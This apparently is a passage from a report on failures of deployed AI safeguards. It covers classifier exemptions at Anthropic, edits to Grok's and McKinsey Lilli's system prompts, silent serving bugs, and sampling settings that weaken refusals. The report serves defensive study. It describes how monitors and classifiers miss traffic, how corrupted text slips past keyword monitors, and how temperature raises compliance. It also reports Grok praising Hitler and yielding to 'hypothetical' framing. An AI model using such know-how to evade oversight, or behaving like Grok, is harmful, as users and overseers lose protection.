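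Letting exemptions expire can interrupt work, including safety work. If renewals come up often, staff may approve them as carelessly as they approve an agent's commands. Requiring a second person to approve each change might help, though that person can get tired too. Expiry also does little when a whole platform inherits its exemption from a label, because an engineer may see one routine renewal for "internal tools" and not know that outside contractors depend on it.

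Separate controls for blocking and logging would have made a larger difference in Anthropic's case. A tester may need to see an answer that the classifier would block, but rarely needs the classifier's verdict to go unrecorded. The stack could record the verdict and mark the traffic as exempt, so that reviewers could filter out known testers and still see the 62 transcripts that did not come from any testing programme.

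Sonnet 5 flagged 1,197 transcripts in eleven months, about 25 a week, which seems manageable because Anthropic's researchers already read about 50 a week from the monitoring of internal AI use. But the real classifiers might have produced many more alarms. Anthropic's newer ones refused 0.05% of harmless queries in ordinary traffic, and the same rate across 133 million exchanges would give about 66,500 false alarms, or 200 a day. Reviewers would need another program to sort the alarms first. Anthropic's internal monitoring uses such a program as a second stage, and it cuts false positives by a factor of about 185, but thezvi notes that in two cases it also discarded most of the true positives.

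Even if nobody had read the log entries, a count of alarms by platform would have shown that dangerous questions were getting answers. Separate flags for blocking and logging can still fail together if one preset turns both off. It is safer if the people who grant exemptions cannot turn off the log. The log should also record every check, including those that find nothing, because otherwise a platform with no alarms looks the same as one with no classifier.

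Both of these measures work only if somebody knows the route exists. Anthropic's February report omitted the feedback platforms, so a review of every exemption on its list of risky routes would have missed them. The remedy is an inventory of every way to reach a model: the public chat page, the API, other companies' cloud platforms, contractors' tools, internal agents and test systems. The inventory should record who can use each route, which safeguards apply and when a probe last confirmed them.

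People who list routes from memory will probably omit the same ones they forgot to protect. A better starting point is the inference engines' request counts, since every request has to pass through an engine to get an answer. If the engines answered 133 million more requests than the classifiers checked, an unprotected route exists, even if nobody has identified it yet. A developer could easily run this comparison every day, but it would work only if the flag that exempts the traffic could not also affect the engines' counts.

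Random sampling can serve as a backup. Thezvi argues that every output should have a small chance of inspection, however harmless its category seems, and that switching off a monitor should set off a loud alarm. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* lists one monitor of the company's internal use that covers certain output from common agent tools in full, and another that checks 0.2% of some other API traffic and, inconsistently, 0.02% of the rest.

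Even a 0.02% sample of the feedback platforms' traffic would have contained about 26,600 exchanges. It would probably have included few or none of the conversations that Sonnet 5 later flagged, so it would have been a poor way to catch an attacker. But a program that checked each sampled exchange for a classifier result would have found the gap almost at once, because none of the exchanges had one.

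## System prompts and configuration files as a single point of control

The flag in Anthropic's lapse exempted one part of the company's traffic. A system prompt affects more because it comes at the start of every conversation, and anyone who can edit it can change a chatbot's behaviour for all its users. Three such changes to Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, went wrong in 2025. In 2026 a security firm reported that outsiders could have rewritten the prompts of an AI assistant at the consultancy McKinsey.

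### How the stack assembles a prompt

A developer usually keeps a system prompt as a template, a text with gaps and conditions that a program completes for each request. xAI publishes the templates for its chat assistant and for the bot that answers people on the social network X on the code-sharing site GitHub. *Make The Prompt Public*, an essay by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, quotes an extract. The template names the model and then lists its abilities. It includes the line about web search only if search is on, and the lines about remembering past conversations only if memory is on.

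Developers can save each edit to a system prompt as a new version and label the one in use. PromptLayer's *xAI prompt management* page advertises a tool for this, which can compare versions, instantly restore an old one, and promote a new one to the live service without a software release. Staff who don't write code can make the edits.

When a message arrives, the stack fetches the live version of the system prompt, fills in its placeholders and may add text from elsewhere. The programmer and blogger Willison (2026) has collected examples of such additions. In August 2025 he asked OpenAI's GPT-5 for the date through the API, and it answered correctly. He then supplied his own system prompt, telling it to speak French, and got the correct date in French. OpenAI was apparently adding a prompt that its customers could not see.

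The model processes the full prompt anew for each request, so an edit takes effect on the next request, apart from any delay while servers refresh their copies. Editing a prompt is also quick. Retraining a model to remove one false belief would be "pretty time-consuming and technically difficult", the AI researcher Matthew Guzdial says in 404 Media's *Why did Grok start talking about white genocide*.

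That speed has ordinary uses. In August 2026, Willison noted that the system prompt for Claude Opus 5 mentioned a suspension of two other Anthropic models that summer. The suspension came after Opus 5's training data ended, so without the passage the model might have denied it. Anthropic has also added an identical passage about responding to rude users to the prompts of several models.

The configuration store can hold the system prompt, the classifier thresholds, the list of tools a model may use, the wording users see after a refusal, and the rules that route each request to a model and a prompt. A bad routing rule could apply a prompt meant for internal tests to public requests, even if nobody had edited any prompt.

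### Three changes to Grok in 2025

In February, days after xAI released Grok 3, users found a new line in its system prompt telling it to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, said an employee who had come from OpenAI made the change without asking anyone because they thought it would help. Babuschkin said xAI reverted the change as soon as people pointed it out, but he did not say how long it had been live or promise new controls. He said the system was "working as it should" because xAI let users read the prompt.

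The second change came at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. People who asked Grok about a baseball player or a picture of a dog got long replies about "white genocide" in South Africa, a far-right conspiracy theory. *New York Times* reporter Aric Toler was the first to document this, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025). *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations* reports that Grok seemed normal again by the next day.

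xAI said in a statement reproduced by VentureBeat that an "unauthorized modification" had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, and that whoever made it had circumvented the company's review process for prompt changes. xAI promised to publish its prompts on GitHub, stop employees from changing them without review, and set up a 24/7 monitoring team.

The company did not disclose the text of the edit or who made it. The only wording in circulation came from Grok's replies, which are unreliable evidence because language models often invent such details. According to those replies, the prompt instructed Grok to accept the conspiracy theory as real, to bring it up even in unrelated replies, and to be sceptical of mainstream narratives. On 15 May Grok also cast doubt on the number of Jews killed in the Holocaust. According to The Decoder, this may have been a side effect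 of the instruction to be sceptical, which would mean that an edit about South Africa had changed answers on a different subject. xAI has not confirmed the connection.

By xAI's account, the third change was an accident, and nobody edited the current prompt. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, an update to code upstream of the bot on X began adding old instructions to the model's input. *Groks instructies*, a web page that reposts xAI's full explanation, lists eleven of them. Most were harmless, such as one to reply in the language of the post. Over the following hours Grok praised Hitler, made antisemitic remarks about people's surnames and called itself "MechaHitler".

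*MechaHitler*, a documentary by 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation concerned with AI risk, reports that users in Poland noticed the bad replies on Tuesday morning, Polish time, before anyone at xAI did. The monitoring team that xAI had promised in May either missed the change or did not act on it overnight. xAI says its staff saw the replies on the morning of 8 July. It disabled the bot at 3:13 that afternoon, about 16 hours after the update.

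xAI removed instructions one at a time and in combination to find the cause, and blamed three lines: a statement that Grok was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", an instruction to match the tone of the post it was answering, and an instruction to reply like a human and keep things engaging. In a hostile thread, matching the tone meant repeating hateful content. A reviewer who read that line on its own might well have approved it, so reviewers need to test prompt changes in conversations as well as read the text.

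xAI apologised late that Friday, as Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports, and said it had removed the old code and rebuilt the system around it. It replayed the posts that had provoked the worst replies, and added monitoring and further checks before release. It already had a procedure for testing the model alone and then the complete bot with its special prompt, but it did not say whether the update of 7 July had gone through it.

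The controls promised in May mostly addressed the risk of an employee editing the prompt. The July fault was in the code that assembled the prompt, so even a perfect review of prompt edits would not have caught it.

### Whether publication would have exposed the July cause

Openness worked in February because users could read the instructions Grok was using. By July they also had the GitHub repository, which probably misled them. On 7 July xAI had published a change telling Grok not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims that were well substantiated. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) linked the antisemitic posts to that change, as Willison did at first. When xAI published its explanation, Willison found that the "not afraid to offend" line had never appeared in the repository's history.

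The published prompt change may still have contributed. Before the worst posts spread, *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reported that users saw a shift and that the programmer Lucas Hansen attributed it to the new prompt. The evidence for the upstream cause comes from xAI's own tests, which outsiders could not repeat on the live system.

xAI was updating the repository by hand, and Willison recommended that it update automatically whenever a new prompt went live. That would keep the public copy current, but it might not have helped in July. If the old instructions were in the bot's code and the repository held only the template files, an automatic copy of those files would have missed them too.

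A more reliable check uses the finished text that the model receives. A developer could save that text for a small sample of requests, blank out the parts that should vary, such as the date, and compare the rest with the approved version. On 7 July this check would have found eleven unexpected instructions in the first sampled request after 11 p.m. An outsider can only approximate the check by asking the bot to repeat its prompt, and the bot may make one up.

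Publishing system prompts is better suited to deterring deliberate manipulation. The AI Futures Project argues that an employee cannot quietly bias a model through a prompt that everyone can read, and that whistleblowers and the law would discourage companies from publishing a false one. But a company can also steer a model through training. The Decoder reports that in tests in April 2025, Grok no longer repeated its earlier criticism of Musk and Trump, although xAI said the prompt had not changed.

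### McKinsey's writable prompts

McKinsey's assistant, Lilli, helps more than 43,000 employees with research, strategy and documents. In early 2026 the security firm CodeWall reported that its AI agent had gained read and write access to Lilli's live database without a login. The database held the system prompts and 46.5 million chat messages. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* reports 95 writable prompts.

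An intruder with that access could have changed the advice Lilli gave to consultants across the firm, or instructed it to leak confidential material in its answers. Neither change would have required a software release, so a review of code changes would not have caught it. The Decoder's *An AI agent hacked McKinsey's internal AI platform in two hours* adds that such an edit would leave none of the usual traces. Because the chats were in the same database, an intruder might also have been able to alter the record of what the assistant had said, and so remove both a safeguard and the evidence of its removal.

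Nobody has reported that this happened. CodeWall sells security testing, and the analyst Edward Kiledjian thinks it probably found a serious flaw but overstated what it had demonstrated. McKinsey's *Statement on strengthening safeguards within the Lilli tool* (2026) confirms the vulnerability and says the firm fixed it within hours. An investigation with an outside forensics company found no evidence that anyone had accessed client data. McKinsey did not say whether it had checked the prompts for changes. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1412* separates what CodeWall reported from what McKinsey confirmed.

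### Why a weak safeguard can do a lot of damage

Grok's history suggests that system prompts were never a strong barrier, so one could argue that their failure matters little. In February 2025, after Grok named Musk and Trump as deserving the death penalty, xAI added an instruction meant to stop such answers. 80,000 Hours reports that users got around it with a little prodding and even obtained instructions for chemical weapons.

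But a system prompt that does little to prevent harm can still cause a lot of it. Developers train models to follow the system prompt, so a user who attacks the prompt has to overcome that training, while a harmful instruction inside the prompt is reinforced by it. xAI concluded that the July instructions had led Grok to "ignore its core values" and to follow the thread when it should have refused. The company also said that the underlying model was not the cause and that other services using Grok models were unaffected. This comes close to a controlled comparison, although those services were not replying to hostile threads on X.

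Trained refusals still worked some of the time. Grok praised Hitler in some replies and called him a genocidal monster in others. It first declined to write about sexual violence against a real person, then complied when users called the request hypothetical, a trick that also works on models with more safety training. Still, xAI judged the behaviour bad enough to turn the bot off. The July update was a common-mode failure because one fault corrupted the prompt and left the trained refusals unable to reliably prevent harmful replies.

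Replacing a system prompt with a bad one can let through far more harmful requests than deleting it. Suppose the prompt stops 20% of harmful requests, the model's trained refusals and a classifier each miss 5%, and all three work independently. About 0.2% of harmful requests then get through. Deleting the prompt raises that only to 0.25%. Replacing it with one under which the model refuses half of harmful requests raises it to 2.5%, more than twelve times the original share. If the same edit also raises the classifier's threshold so that it misses 60%, the share rises to 30%.

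It is less certain how far a bad prompt can push a well-trained model. The programmer Ian Bicking, whom Willison quotes, objected that a small prompt change could not push other companies' models into racism and Nazism. On this view, the fault was xAI's loose approach to safety training, and the prompt only exposed it. The prompt and the training could both be at fault. Stronger training should reduce the damage from a bad prompt, but the Grok cases cannot show by how much, since they all involve one company's models.

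In 2024, Google's Gemini drew Vikings and Nazi soldiers as Black and brown people. The AI Futures Project attributes this to a prompt instruction to show different genders and ethnicities in every picture of people. The instruction was well meant, and no attacker was involved. Strong training against hateful content would not necessarily prevent this kind of failure, because the model is following its developer's instruction in a case the developer had not considered.

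### Classifiers and permissions

The Grok incidents are good evidence that altered instructions can change a model's answers across a public service within hours. They are much weaker evidence about the other safeguards that may be stored with the prompt, because none of the accounts mentions a change to Grok's tools, classifier thresholds or access rules.

On the evening of 8 July, xAI said it had "taken action to ban hate speech before Grok posts on X", according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025). xAI may have added a new output filter, tightened an existing one, or done something else. If a filter was already running, it let praise of Hitler through for hours, but nothing suggests that the upstream update had switched it off.

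In McKinsey's case, according to The Decoder, the databases that held the prompts also held model configurations. An intruder could perhaps have changed both, though CodeWall is not reported to have tried, and it is unclear whether the configurations included any safety thresholds. Anthropic's flag, which was unrelated to any prompt, is still the best evidence that one setting can disable classifiers.

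Whether one failure can disable several safeguards at a company depends on who can edit each of them. If one account can edit the prompt, the thresholds and the tool permissions, a single mistake or stolen password could weaken all three, unless the system that stores them rejects changes that a second person has not approved. xAI evidently did not enforce its review process this way in May, since someone changed the live prompt without going through it.

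## Serving bugs that change model outputs without an error message

A chatbot's answers can also change when its prompt, flags and weights haven't. The serving stack does many calculations to produce each word, and a fault in those calculations often changes the word instead of causing a crash. The service then reports success because it has returned an answer.

### How scores become a token

For each position in an answer, the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Meta's Llama 3 models have about 128,000 tokens to score. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, set out how most modern inference engines turn those scores into one token. The engine discards all but the k tokens with the highest scores (top-k filtering), then keeps only the likeliest of these, up to a set share of the total probability (top-p filtering). For each token that remains,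 it draws a random number g and picks the token with the largest value of:

score + T × g

T is the temperature, which controls how random the choice is. At a temperature of zero, the engine always picks the token with the highest score, a method called greedy decoding. The random numbers are generated from a starting value called a seed, so the same scores and seed always give the same token. The model reads each chosen token before it scores the next one, so a single changed token can change the rest of the answer.

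Several parts of the stack can alter the choice. A router can send the request to a server with different settings. Computers also keep only a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. If a chip kept three digits, adding 0.4 to 100 twice would give 100, because each sum would round down to 100, but adding 0.4 to 0.4 first and then adding 100 would give 101. Engines process many users' requests together in batches, and the size of a batch can change the order of the sums, so one person's answer can depend slightly on how busy the server is.

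A compiler, which translates a program into instructions for a particular chip, can produce wrong instructions from correct code. Errors can also come from the KV cache, where the serving engine stores intermediate results for text it has already processed so that it doesn't have to recompute them. A wrong or coarsely rounded entry affects every token that depends on it.

Bugs that change outputs without an error message are common in open-source inference engines. *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines* (2025) covers five engines and finds that over 35% of bugs cause symptoms other than a crash. In *Ekka* (2026), Gu, Zhang and colleagues collected 90 silent errors from the public bug reports of two popular engines, vLLM and SGLang, and analysed the 70 that developers had closed. The most common symptom, in 43.8% of cases, was text that looked fine but scored worse on standard tests.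 The causes were spread across the software: 30.6% were in the engine's own logic, 25.5% in model definition or setup, 24.5% in kernels (the small programs that do the arithmetic on the chip), and 19.4% in rounding alone.

In one case, vLLM ran Google's Gemma 3 model with a bug in how the model used earlier text. Asked to total a food order, the model wrote out fluent steps and answered $100, while a reference program running the same model answered $29. The model's accuracy on one benchmark fell by nearly 30%. The developers pursued wrong explanations for months before they found the cause.

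### ChatGPT in February 2024

An early public case was much easier to notice. On 20 February 2024, ChatGPT began producing incoherent replies. Gizmodo quotes a user who saw replies start normally and then "devolve into nonsense". OpenAI's *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT* (2024) traces the fault to an optimisation that caused kernels to give wrong results on certain configurations of GPUs. As a result, the model picked slightly wrong token numbers, which translated into words that made no sense together.

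People could see that something was wrong without running a benchmark. OpenAI identified the issue seven minutes after opening an investigation, and ChatGPT was operating normally about seven and a half hours later.

### Three bugs in Claude in August and September 2025

Anthropic took far longer to deal with three subtler bugs, described in InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues*. The first, a routing error, sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for long contexts, meaning much longer conversations or documents. Anthropic's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), describes the share as "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests, but it reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August.

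The second was a misconfiguration of servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. It caused an error while the model was generating tokens and corrupted the output.

The third problem came from a latent compiler bug. Finding the exact top k among so many scores takes time, so the engine used an approximate method on TPUs. The bug made this step go wrong, and according to Karvonen and colleagues, the engine systematically failed to pick the most likely tokens.

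| Bug | Models affected | Dates in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Routing to the wrong servers | Sonnet 4 | 5 August to 4 September, worse from 29 August |
| Misconfigured TPU servers | Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 | 25 to 28 August |
| | Sonnet 4 | 25 August to 2 September |
| Compiler fault in top-k selection | Haiku 3.5 and some Sonnet 4 requests, later also traced to Opus 3 | 26 August to 5 September |

The dates in the last row come from an entry in Anthropic's log that does not name the compiler but appears to describe the same bug. If so, all three bugs were affecting some Sonnet 4 requests between 26 August and 2 September. The problems users reported varied in kind and frequency across hardware, and did not point to any single cause. Later accounts also differ on which bug caused which symptoms. Karvonen and colleagues blame the selection fault for Thai or Chinese characters in answers to English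 questions and for obvious errors in code, while The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* lists odd characters and broken code as a separate problem.

Anthropic opened an incident in early September, about four weeks after the routing bug began. Willison (2025), in *Anthropic*, quotes the company's explanation that its evaluations "simply didn't capture the degradation users were reporting", partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. Small faults are also hard to detect in average scores. Suppose a bug affects 1% of requests and lowers accuracy on them by 30 points. Overall accuracy falls by 0.3 points, which is less than the margin of error of about 1.3 points either way on a 3,000-question test where the model scores 85%. If the bug affected 16% of requests, accuracy would fall by nearly 5 points, which would be easy to see if the test ran through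 the affected servers during an hour when the share was that high.

Privacy rules also slowed the diagnosis. Anthropic's engineers have limited access to conversations, particularly those that users have not submitted as feedback, so they often could not see the bad answers they needed to reproduce. These limits protect users, and they are a good reason to run tests on traffic the company generates itself, which its engineers can read freely.

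Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations, evaluations in more places, and better tools for investigating user reports. InfoQ quotes the programmer Mike Hearn, who thought this relied too heavily on evaluations. He said that unit tests (small automatic checks of individual pieces of code) appeared to be missing, and that Anthropic's published example for the compiler bug only printed its outputs. His criticism is reasonable, because a direct test of the top-k step could compare its result with an exact calculation, without judging the quality of an answer. But the test would have to run on the same chip and compiler version that customers use, and Anthropic serves Claude on three kinds of chip.

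### Three changes to Claude Code in spring 2026

Users of Anthropic's coding tool began to complain again in March 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces those complaints to three changes in the software around the model; the inference engine was working properly.

On 4 March the company lowered the tool's default reasoning effort from high to medium, because long thinking sometimes made the screen appear frozen. It reversed the change on 7 April after users said they preferred better answers.

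The second change, on 26 March, involved caching. Claude's earlier reasoning normally stays in the conversation so that Claude has a record of why it made each edit. Anthropic wanted to delete that reasoning once, after an hour of inactivity, to make old sessions cheaper to resume, but a bug deleted it on every later turn too. Claude kept working with less and less record of its reasons, and users noticed that it forgot things, repeated itself and made odd choices of tool.

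This bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test, and Anthropic's own staff using the tool. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and an unrelated change to how the tool displayed reasoning hid it in most command-line sessions. Anthropic took over a week to confirm the cause and fixed it on 10 April. When Anthropic later had two models review the faulty code, Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug but Opus 4.6 did not.

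The third change, made on 16 April, added a line to the system prompt that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and most final answers to 100 words. Weeks of internal testing had shown no problem. A broader set of evaluations then showed a 3% drop on one test, and Anthropic removed the line on 20 April.

Only the caching change was a bug in the usual sense, since the other two changes worked as intended. All three were hard to separate because, as in 2025, they affected different users on different schedules and together looked like a general decline. In both years, user reports led Anthropic to the causes.

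### What such a bug could do to safeguards

OpenAI and Anthropic reported all of these incidents as quality problems. In these accounts, neither company mentions a refusal that stopped working or a classifier that failed to block something it should have, so any harm to safeguards is inferred from how the systems work.

The nearest direct evidence concerns ordinary rounding differences. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026) examined whether a model might refuse a request that arrives alone but comply when it arrives in a batch. In a first test on three small models, automatic scoring found that safety outcomes changed in 0.51% of cases, compared with 0.14% for ordinary questions. However, when a person read 63 of the apparent changes, only 17 were real, which lowers the 0.51% rate to about 0.16%.

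A larger test with 15 models found no general tendency for safety behaviour to change more than other behaviour. Of the changes in refusals, 159 went from compliance to refusal and 81 the other way. Across models, changes ranged from none to 2.39%, and the models whose text varied most were also the most likely to change their refusals. So rounding rarely changes whether a model refuses, and when it does, the change is often in the safe direction. A real bug can disturb the scores far more.

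How badly a serving bug damages several safeguards at once depends on where it occurs. A fault in computing the scores could affect the model's refusals and any classifier or probe that shares the engine. A fault in picking the token affects only models that generate text. A bug like the 2025 top-k fault would not affect a classifier whose score the stack reads directly, because the engine never has to pick a token for it.

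A classifier that writes its verdict as a word is more vulnerable. Suppose it gives "harmful" a probability of 97% and "safe" nearly all the rest. If the engine drops the most likely token, the verdict becomes "safe". But the same fault would turn "safe" into "harmful" for innocent requests, and the many blocked users would probably alert the company within minutes.

The effect on the model's trained refusals is harder to predict. The first few tokens of a refusal probably matter most, because the rest of the answer follows from them. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* shows that in reasoning models, small rounding differences in early tokens can grow into a different chain of thought, although it measures accuracy, not refusals. If a bug removed the most likely opening of a refusal, the model might just refuse in other words, but it might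 start with "Sure" if it had been close to answering the request.

Corrupted text could also get past a monitor. A program that searches answers for the names of pathogens would miss a name with a stray Thai character in the middle, while a human reader could still work it out. The caching bug in Claude Code suggests that if software deleted an agent's earlier reasoning that it should leave certain files alone, the agent might later change them.

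Suppose that trained refusals and a classifier each miss 5% of harmful requests, independently, and that a bug raises the miss rate to 50% on 1% of traffic. If the bug affects only one layer, the share of harmful requests that gets through rises from 0.25% to about 0.27%. If it affects both, the share roughly doubles, to 0.5%. This assumes that the model still gives useful answers. A fault as severe as ChatGPT's in 2024 would also have ruined instructions for a weapon, so bugs that leave the model competent are more dangerous.

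### Checking live outputs

The simplest check is to send the same synthetic probes every few minutes and compare the answers with saved ones. This would catch a fault like ChatGPT's at once, but smaller differences are harder to interpret because answers also vary when the engine is working correctly. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which 1,000 runs of one prompt, with greedy decoding on the same engine, gave 80 different answers. Comparing something coarser, such as whether the model refused, avoids most false alarms from this variation.

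Fixed test prompts also have to reach the faulty servers to reveal a bug. If a routing bug affects 1% of requests at random, a developer needs about 300 test requests for a 95% chance that at least one is misrouted. A bug that depends on request length or an hour of inactivity may never affect a short, fresh test prompt.

A change to the serving engine can alter individual answers while barely affecting benchmark accuracy, which developers often rely on to approve such changes. In *Exact on Paper*, Rane (2026) ran a small model on 3,380 questions in mathematics, general knowledge and programming, changing one engine setting at a time. Storing the KV cache at lower precision changed accuracy by only 0.13 points, but compared with one of the reference runs, 63 answers had become right and 61 had become wrong. Similarly, the overall rate on a refusal benchmark could stay steady while the model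 starts to answer some dangerous requests and to refuse others it used to answer.

Counting changes in individual answers is more sensitive, but the developer has to know how many answers change when nothing has been altered. In Rane's test, restarting the same engine with the same settings switched 1.38% of answers between right and wrong, and shuffling the order of the questions switched 1.72%. The lower-precision cache switched 3.36%. Rane recommends measuring normal variation from at least three runs. Pairs of unchanged runs differed on 25 to 62 questions, and a comparison based on one pair with few differences wrongly failed an unchanged configuration.

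#### Comparing an API with a reference model

Customers cannot inspect a company's engine, but they can compare its answers with those of a copy they trust. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat this as a statistical question: do two collections of answers come from the same source? They measure the similarity of two answers to the same prompt by counting the positions at which both have the same token. They then calculate the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

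MMD = average similarity within collection 1 + average similarity within collection 2 − 2 × average similarity between the collections

If the same model produced both collections, answers from different collections are about as similar as answers from the same collection, so the result is close to zero. Shuffling the answers between the collections many times shows how large a result chance alone would produce.

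With 25 prompts and ten answers to each, the test detected changes such as lower precision or a hidden watermark with a median probability of 77.4%. It was much worse at distinguishing a model run in 16-bit precision from one run in 32-bit. In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial services offering Llama models, for less than a dollar each, and 11 gave answers that differed from those of the weights Meta had released. One service's answers were about as far from the original model's as those of a different company's model. Liang co-founded Together AI, whose services all passed. The paper discloses his role and says that he did not share the results with the company before publication.

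The test can detect a difference without identifying its cause, so a deliberate improvement looks the same as a bug. If a model's weights are secret, outsiders can only compare its current answers with older ones, which won't reveal a fault that was already present when the older answers were collected. The test is also poor at detecting faults that affect a small share of traffic. The MMD is a squared distance, so if 1% of requests go to a faulty server, it is one ten-thousandth of what it would be if all of them did. A company can avoid this problem by testing each group of servers separately, but its customers usually can't choose which server they use.

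Similar comparisons exist for agents. *AgentProv* (2026) applies the MMD to an agent's choice of tool, counting two actions as similar only if they make the same choice on the same kind of test. Moonshot published software for checking the vendors that serve its Kimi K2 model. Karvonen and colleagues report that some vendors' tool calls were only 61% to 72% similar to the reference, though they call the measure coarse. Checking tool calls makes sense for agents, but a vendor could pass even if its copy of the model refused fewer dangerous requests than the reference.

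#### Replaying answers and making them repeatable

A company with access to the weights can do better by replaying its own answers. In the method Karvonen and colleagues propose, a trusted program takes an answer the service has already given, recomputes the scores at each position, adds the random numbers generated from the same seed, and checks which token it would have picked. Over 98% of tokens normally match. When one does not, the method measures how far its score fell below the expected token's, so large gaps count for more than near ties.

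The method needed only about 300 tokens to detect a model stored at 4-bit precision almost perfectly. Detecting a lower-precision KV cache took between 1,000 and 5,000 tokens. The method also found simulated bugs that picked a token at random 1% of the time. With one model, however, it worked less well when the bug chose between only the two most likely tokens and the trusted runs came from several kinds of hardware.

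A second version compares compressed activations and can detect 4-bit precision from as few as two tokens. But it does not check how the engine picked the token, so it would probably have missed Claude's top-k fault. Both versions also need a reference that does not have the same bug. If Anthropic had replayed its TPU answers on TPUs with the same compiler, the reference might have dropped the same tokens, but a replay on other chips would have had a good chance of exposing the fault.

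After a check flags a problem, engineers still have to find the cause. Gu and colleagues built a tool that runs the suspect engine alongside a reference and uses AI agents to match their internal steps, looking for the first place where the numbers diverge. Its first diagnosis was correct in 80% of cases, at a cost of about $30 per case, and it found four errors unknown to the engines' developers.

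These bugs would be easier to detect if a correct engine always gave the same answer to the same prompt. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) shows how to do this with batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order however many requests share the server. With these kernels, Rane's restarted and reordered runs matched word for word on all 3,380 questions, and generation was only about 4% slower. The outputs also matched under seven optimisations that are exact in theory, while the lower-precision cache still changed 3.91% of results. In Kadadekar's study, 22 of 55 suspect changes, some of them in refusals, reappeared on the standard engine, and none did with the batch-invariant kernels.

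A developer could then run a set of dangerous prompts before and after every update and treat any difference as an effect of the update. This comparison works only within one type of chip, which limits its use for a company that uses three. It also cannot reveal an error that was present before the update and remains after it, because the engine would produce the same wrong output both times.

Researchers have so far applied most of these methods to encyclopaedia passages, casual chats and school mathematics. Kadadekar recommends testing refusals on the exact stack that will serve the public, with the same batch settings, and including ordinary questions for comparison. If the model and the classifier share an engine, it would also make sense to record the classifier's score on each prompt, because an update that changes both the refusals and the scores has affected two safeguards at once.

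## How quantization, chat templates and sampling settings weaken trained refusals

Companies deliberately change models between testing and release. They quantize the weights, storing them at lower precision so that the model fits on cheaper hardware. They also choose a chat template and set how randomly the engine picks each token. Ferrara (2026) points out in *The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship* that companies quantize almost every language model that reaches a broad audience, and that the compressed version inherits the original's safety evaluation, usually without being rechecked. Refusals often survive quantization, but some compressed models lose most of them and still pass ordinary quality checks.

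### How temperature changes the odds of a refusal

Suppose an answer has only two possible openings, one that begins a refusal and one that begins to comply, and the refusal's score is higher by d. At temperature T, the probability P that the engine picks the compliant opening is:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(d/T))

where e is about 2.718.

| Refusal's lead (d) | Temperature 0 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
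|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0% | 1.8% | 11.9% |
| 3 | 0% | 4.7% | 18.2% |
| −1 (compliance leads) | 100% | 73.1% | 62.2% |

With a lead of 4, the model complies 1.8% of the time at temperature 1 and 11.9% at temperature 2. If rounding error from quantization cuts the lead to 3, compliance at temperature 1 rises to 4.7%. If a user makes ten independent tries with the lead at 4, the chance that the model complies at least once is about 17% at temperature 1 and 72% at temperature 2.

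This two-choice model is a simplification. A real model can refuse in many different words, and it can begin to comply and then stop.

Top-p filtering can matter as much as temperature. If an engine applies the temperature first and then keeps only the most likely tokens needed to reach 95% of the probability, it always picks a refusal with a lead of 4 at temperature 1, because the refusal has 98.2% of the probability. At temperature 2 the refusal has only 88.1%, so the engine also keeps the compliant opening, and the chance of compliance rises from zero to 11.9%. An engineer who loosened the filter to make answers more varied might not know that refusals depended on it.

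In 2023 Huang and colleagues tested safety training by varying temperature, top-k and top-p. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) repeated the test in *Q-resafe* on two full-precision models. Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat answered 0.3% of harmful requests in the baseline test and 29.8% at a temperature of 0.95. The rate for Google's Gemma-7B-Instruct hardly changed, from 9.2% to 9.4%. Llama was therefore the less safe of the two under the changed settings, despite its much lower baseline rate.

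A higher temperature can make a model's refusals less consistent without making it comply more often. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) gave 876 harmful prompts to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, using four temperatures and five random seeds. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of prompts got different verdicts (refusal, partial answer or compliance) in different runs. For Llama 3.1 8B, the share of prompts whose verdict changed between seeds rose from 5.1% at temperature 0 to 23.6% at temperature 1. But the overall compliance rate was lowest at temperature 1, at 3.0%. Larsen suspects that some answers at that temperature were too incoherent to count as help.

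The last row of the table suggests another reason. Raising the temperature moves every choice towards even odds, so the model complies with more of the requests it used to refuse and refuses more of those it used to accept. The average can therefore change little while individual answers change a lot. *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment* (Prasad and Pal, 2026) found this in some of its nine models. At temperature 1, its measure of changed decisions reached 53.0%, even where the average attack success rate changed only modestly.

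Much of the instability occurs with requests whose harmfulness is debatable. In Larsen's study of Llama 3.1 8B, 89.3% of prompts about copyrighted material were unstable, but none of the 15 prompts about self-harm were. Testing only one answer per prompt gave the same verdict as repeated sampling 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1, so Larsen recommends testing at least three answers per prompt at low temperatures and more at higher ones.

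### Missing and mismatched chat templates

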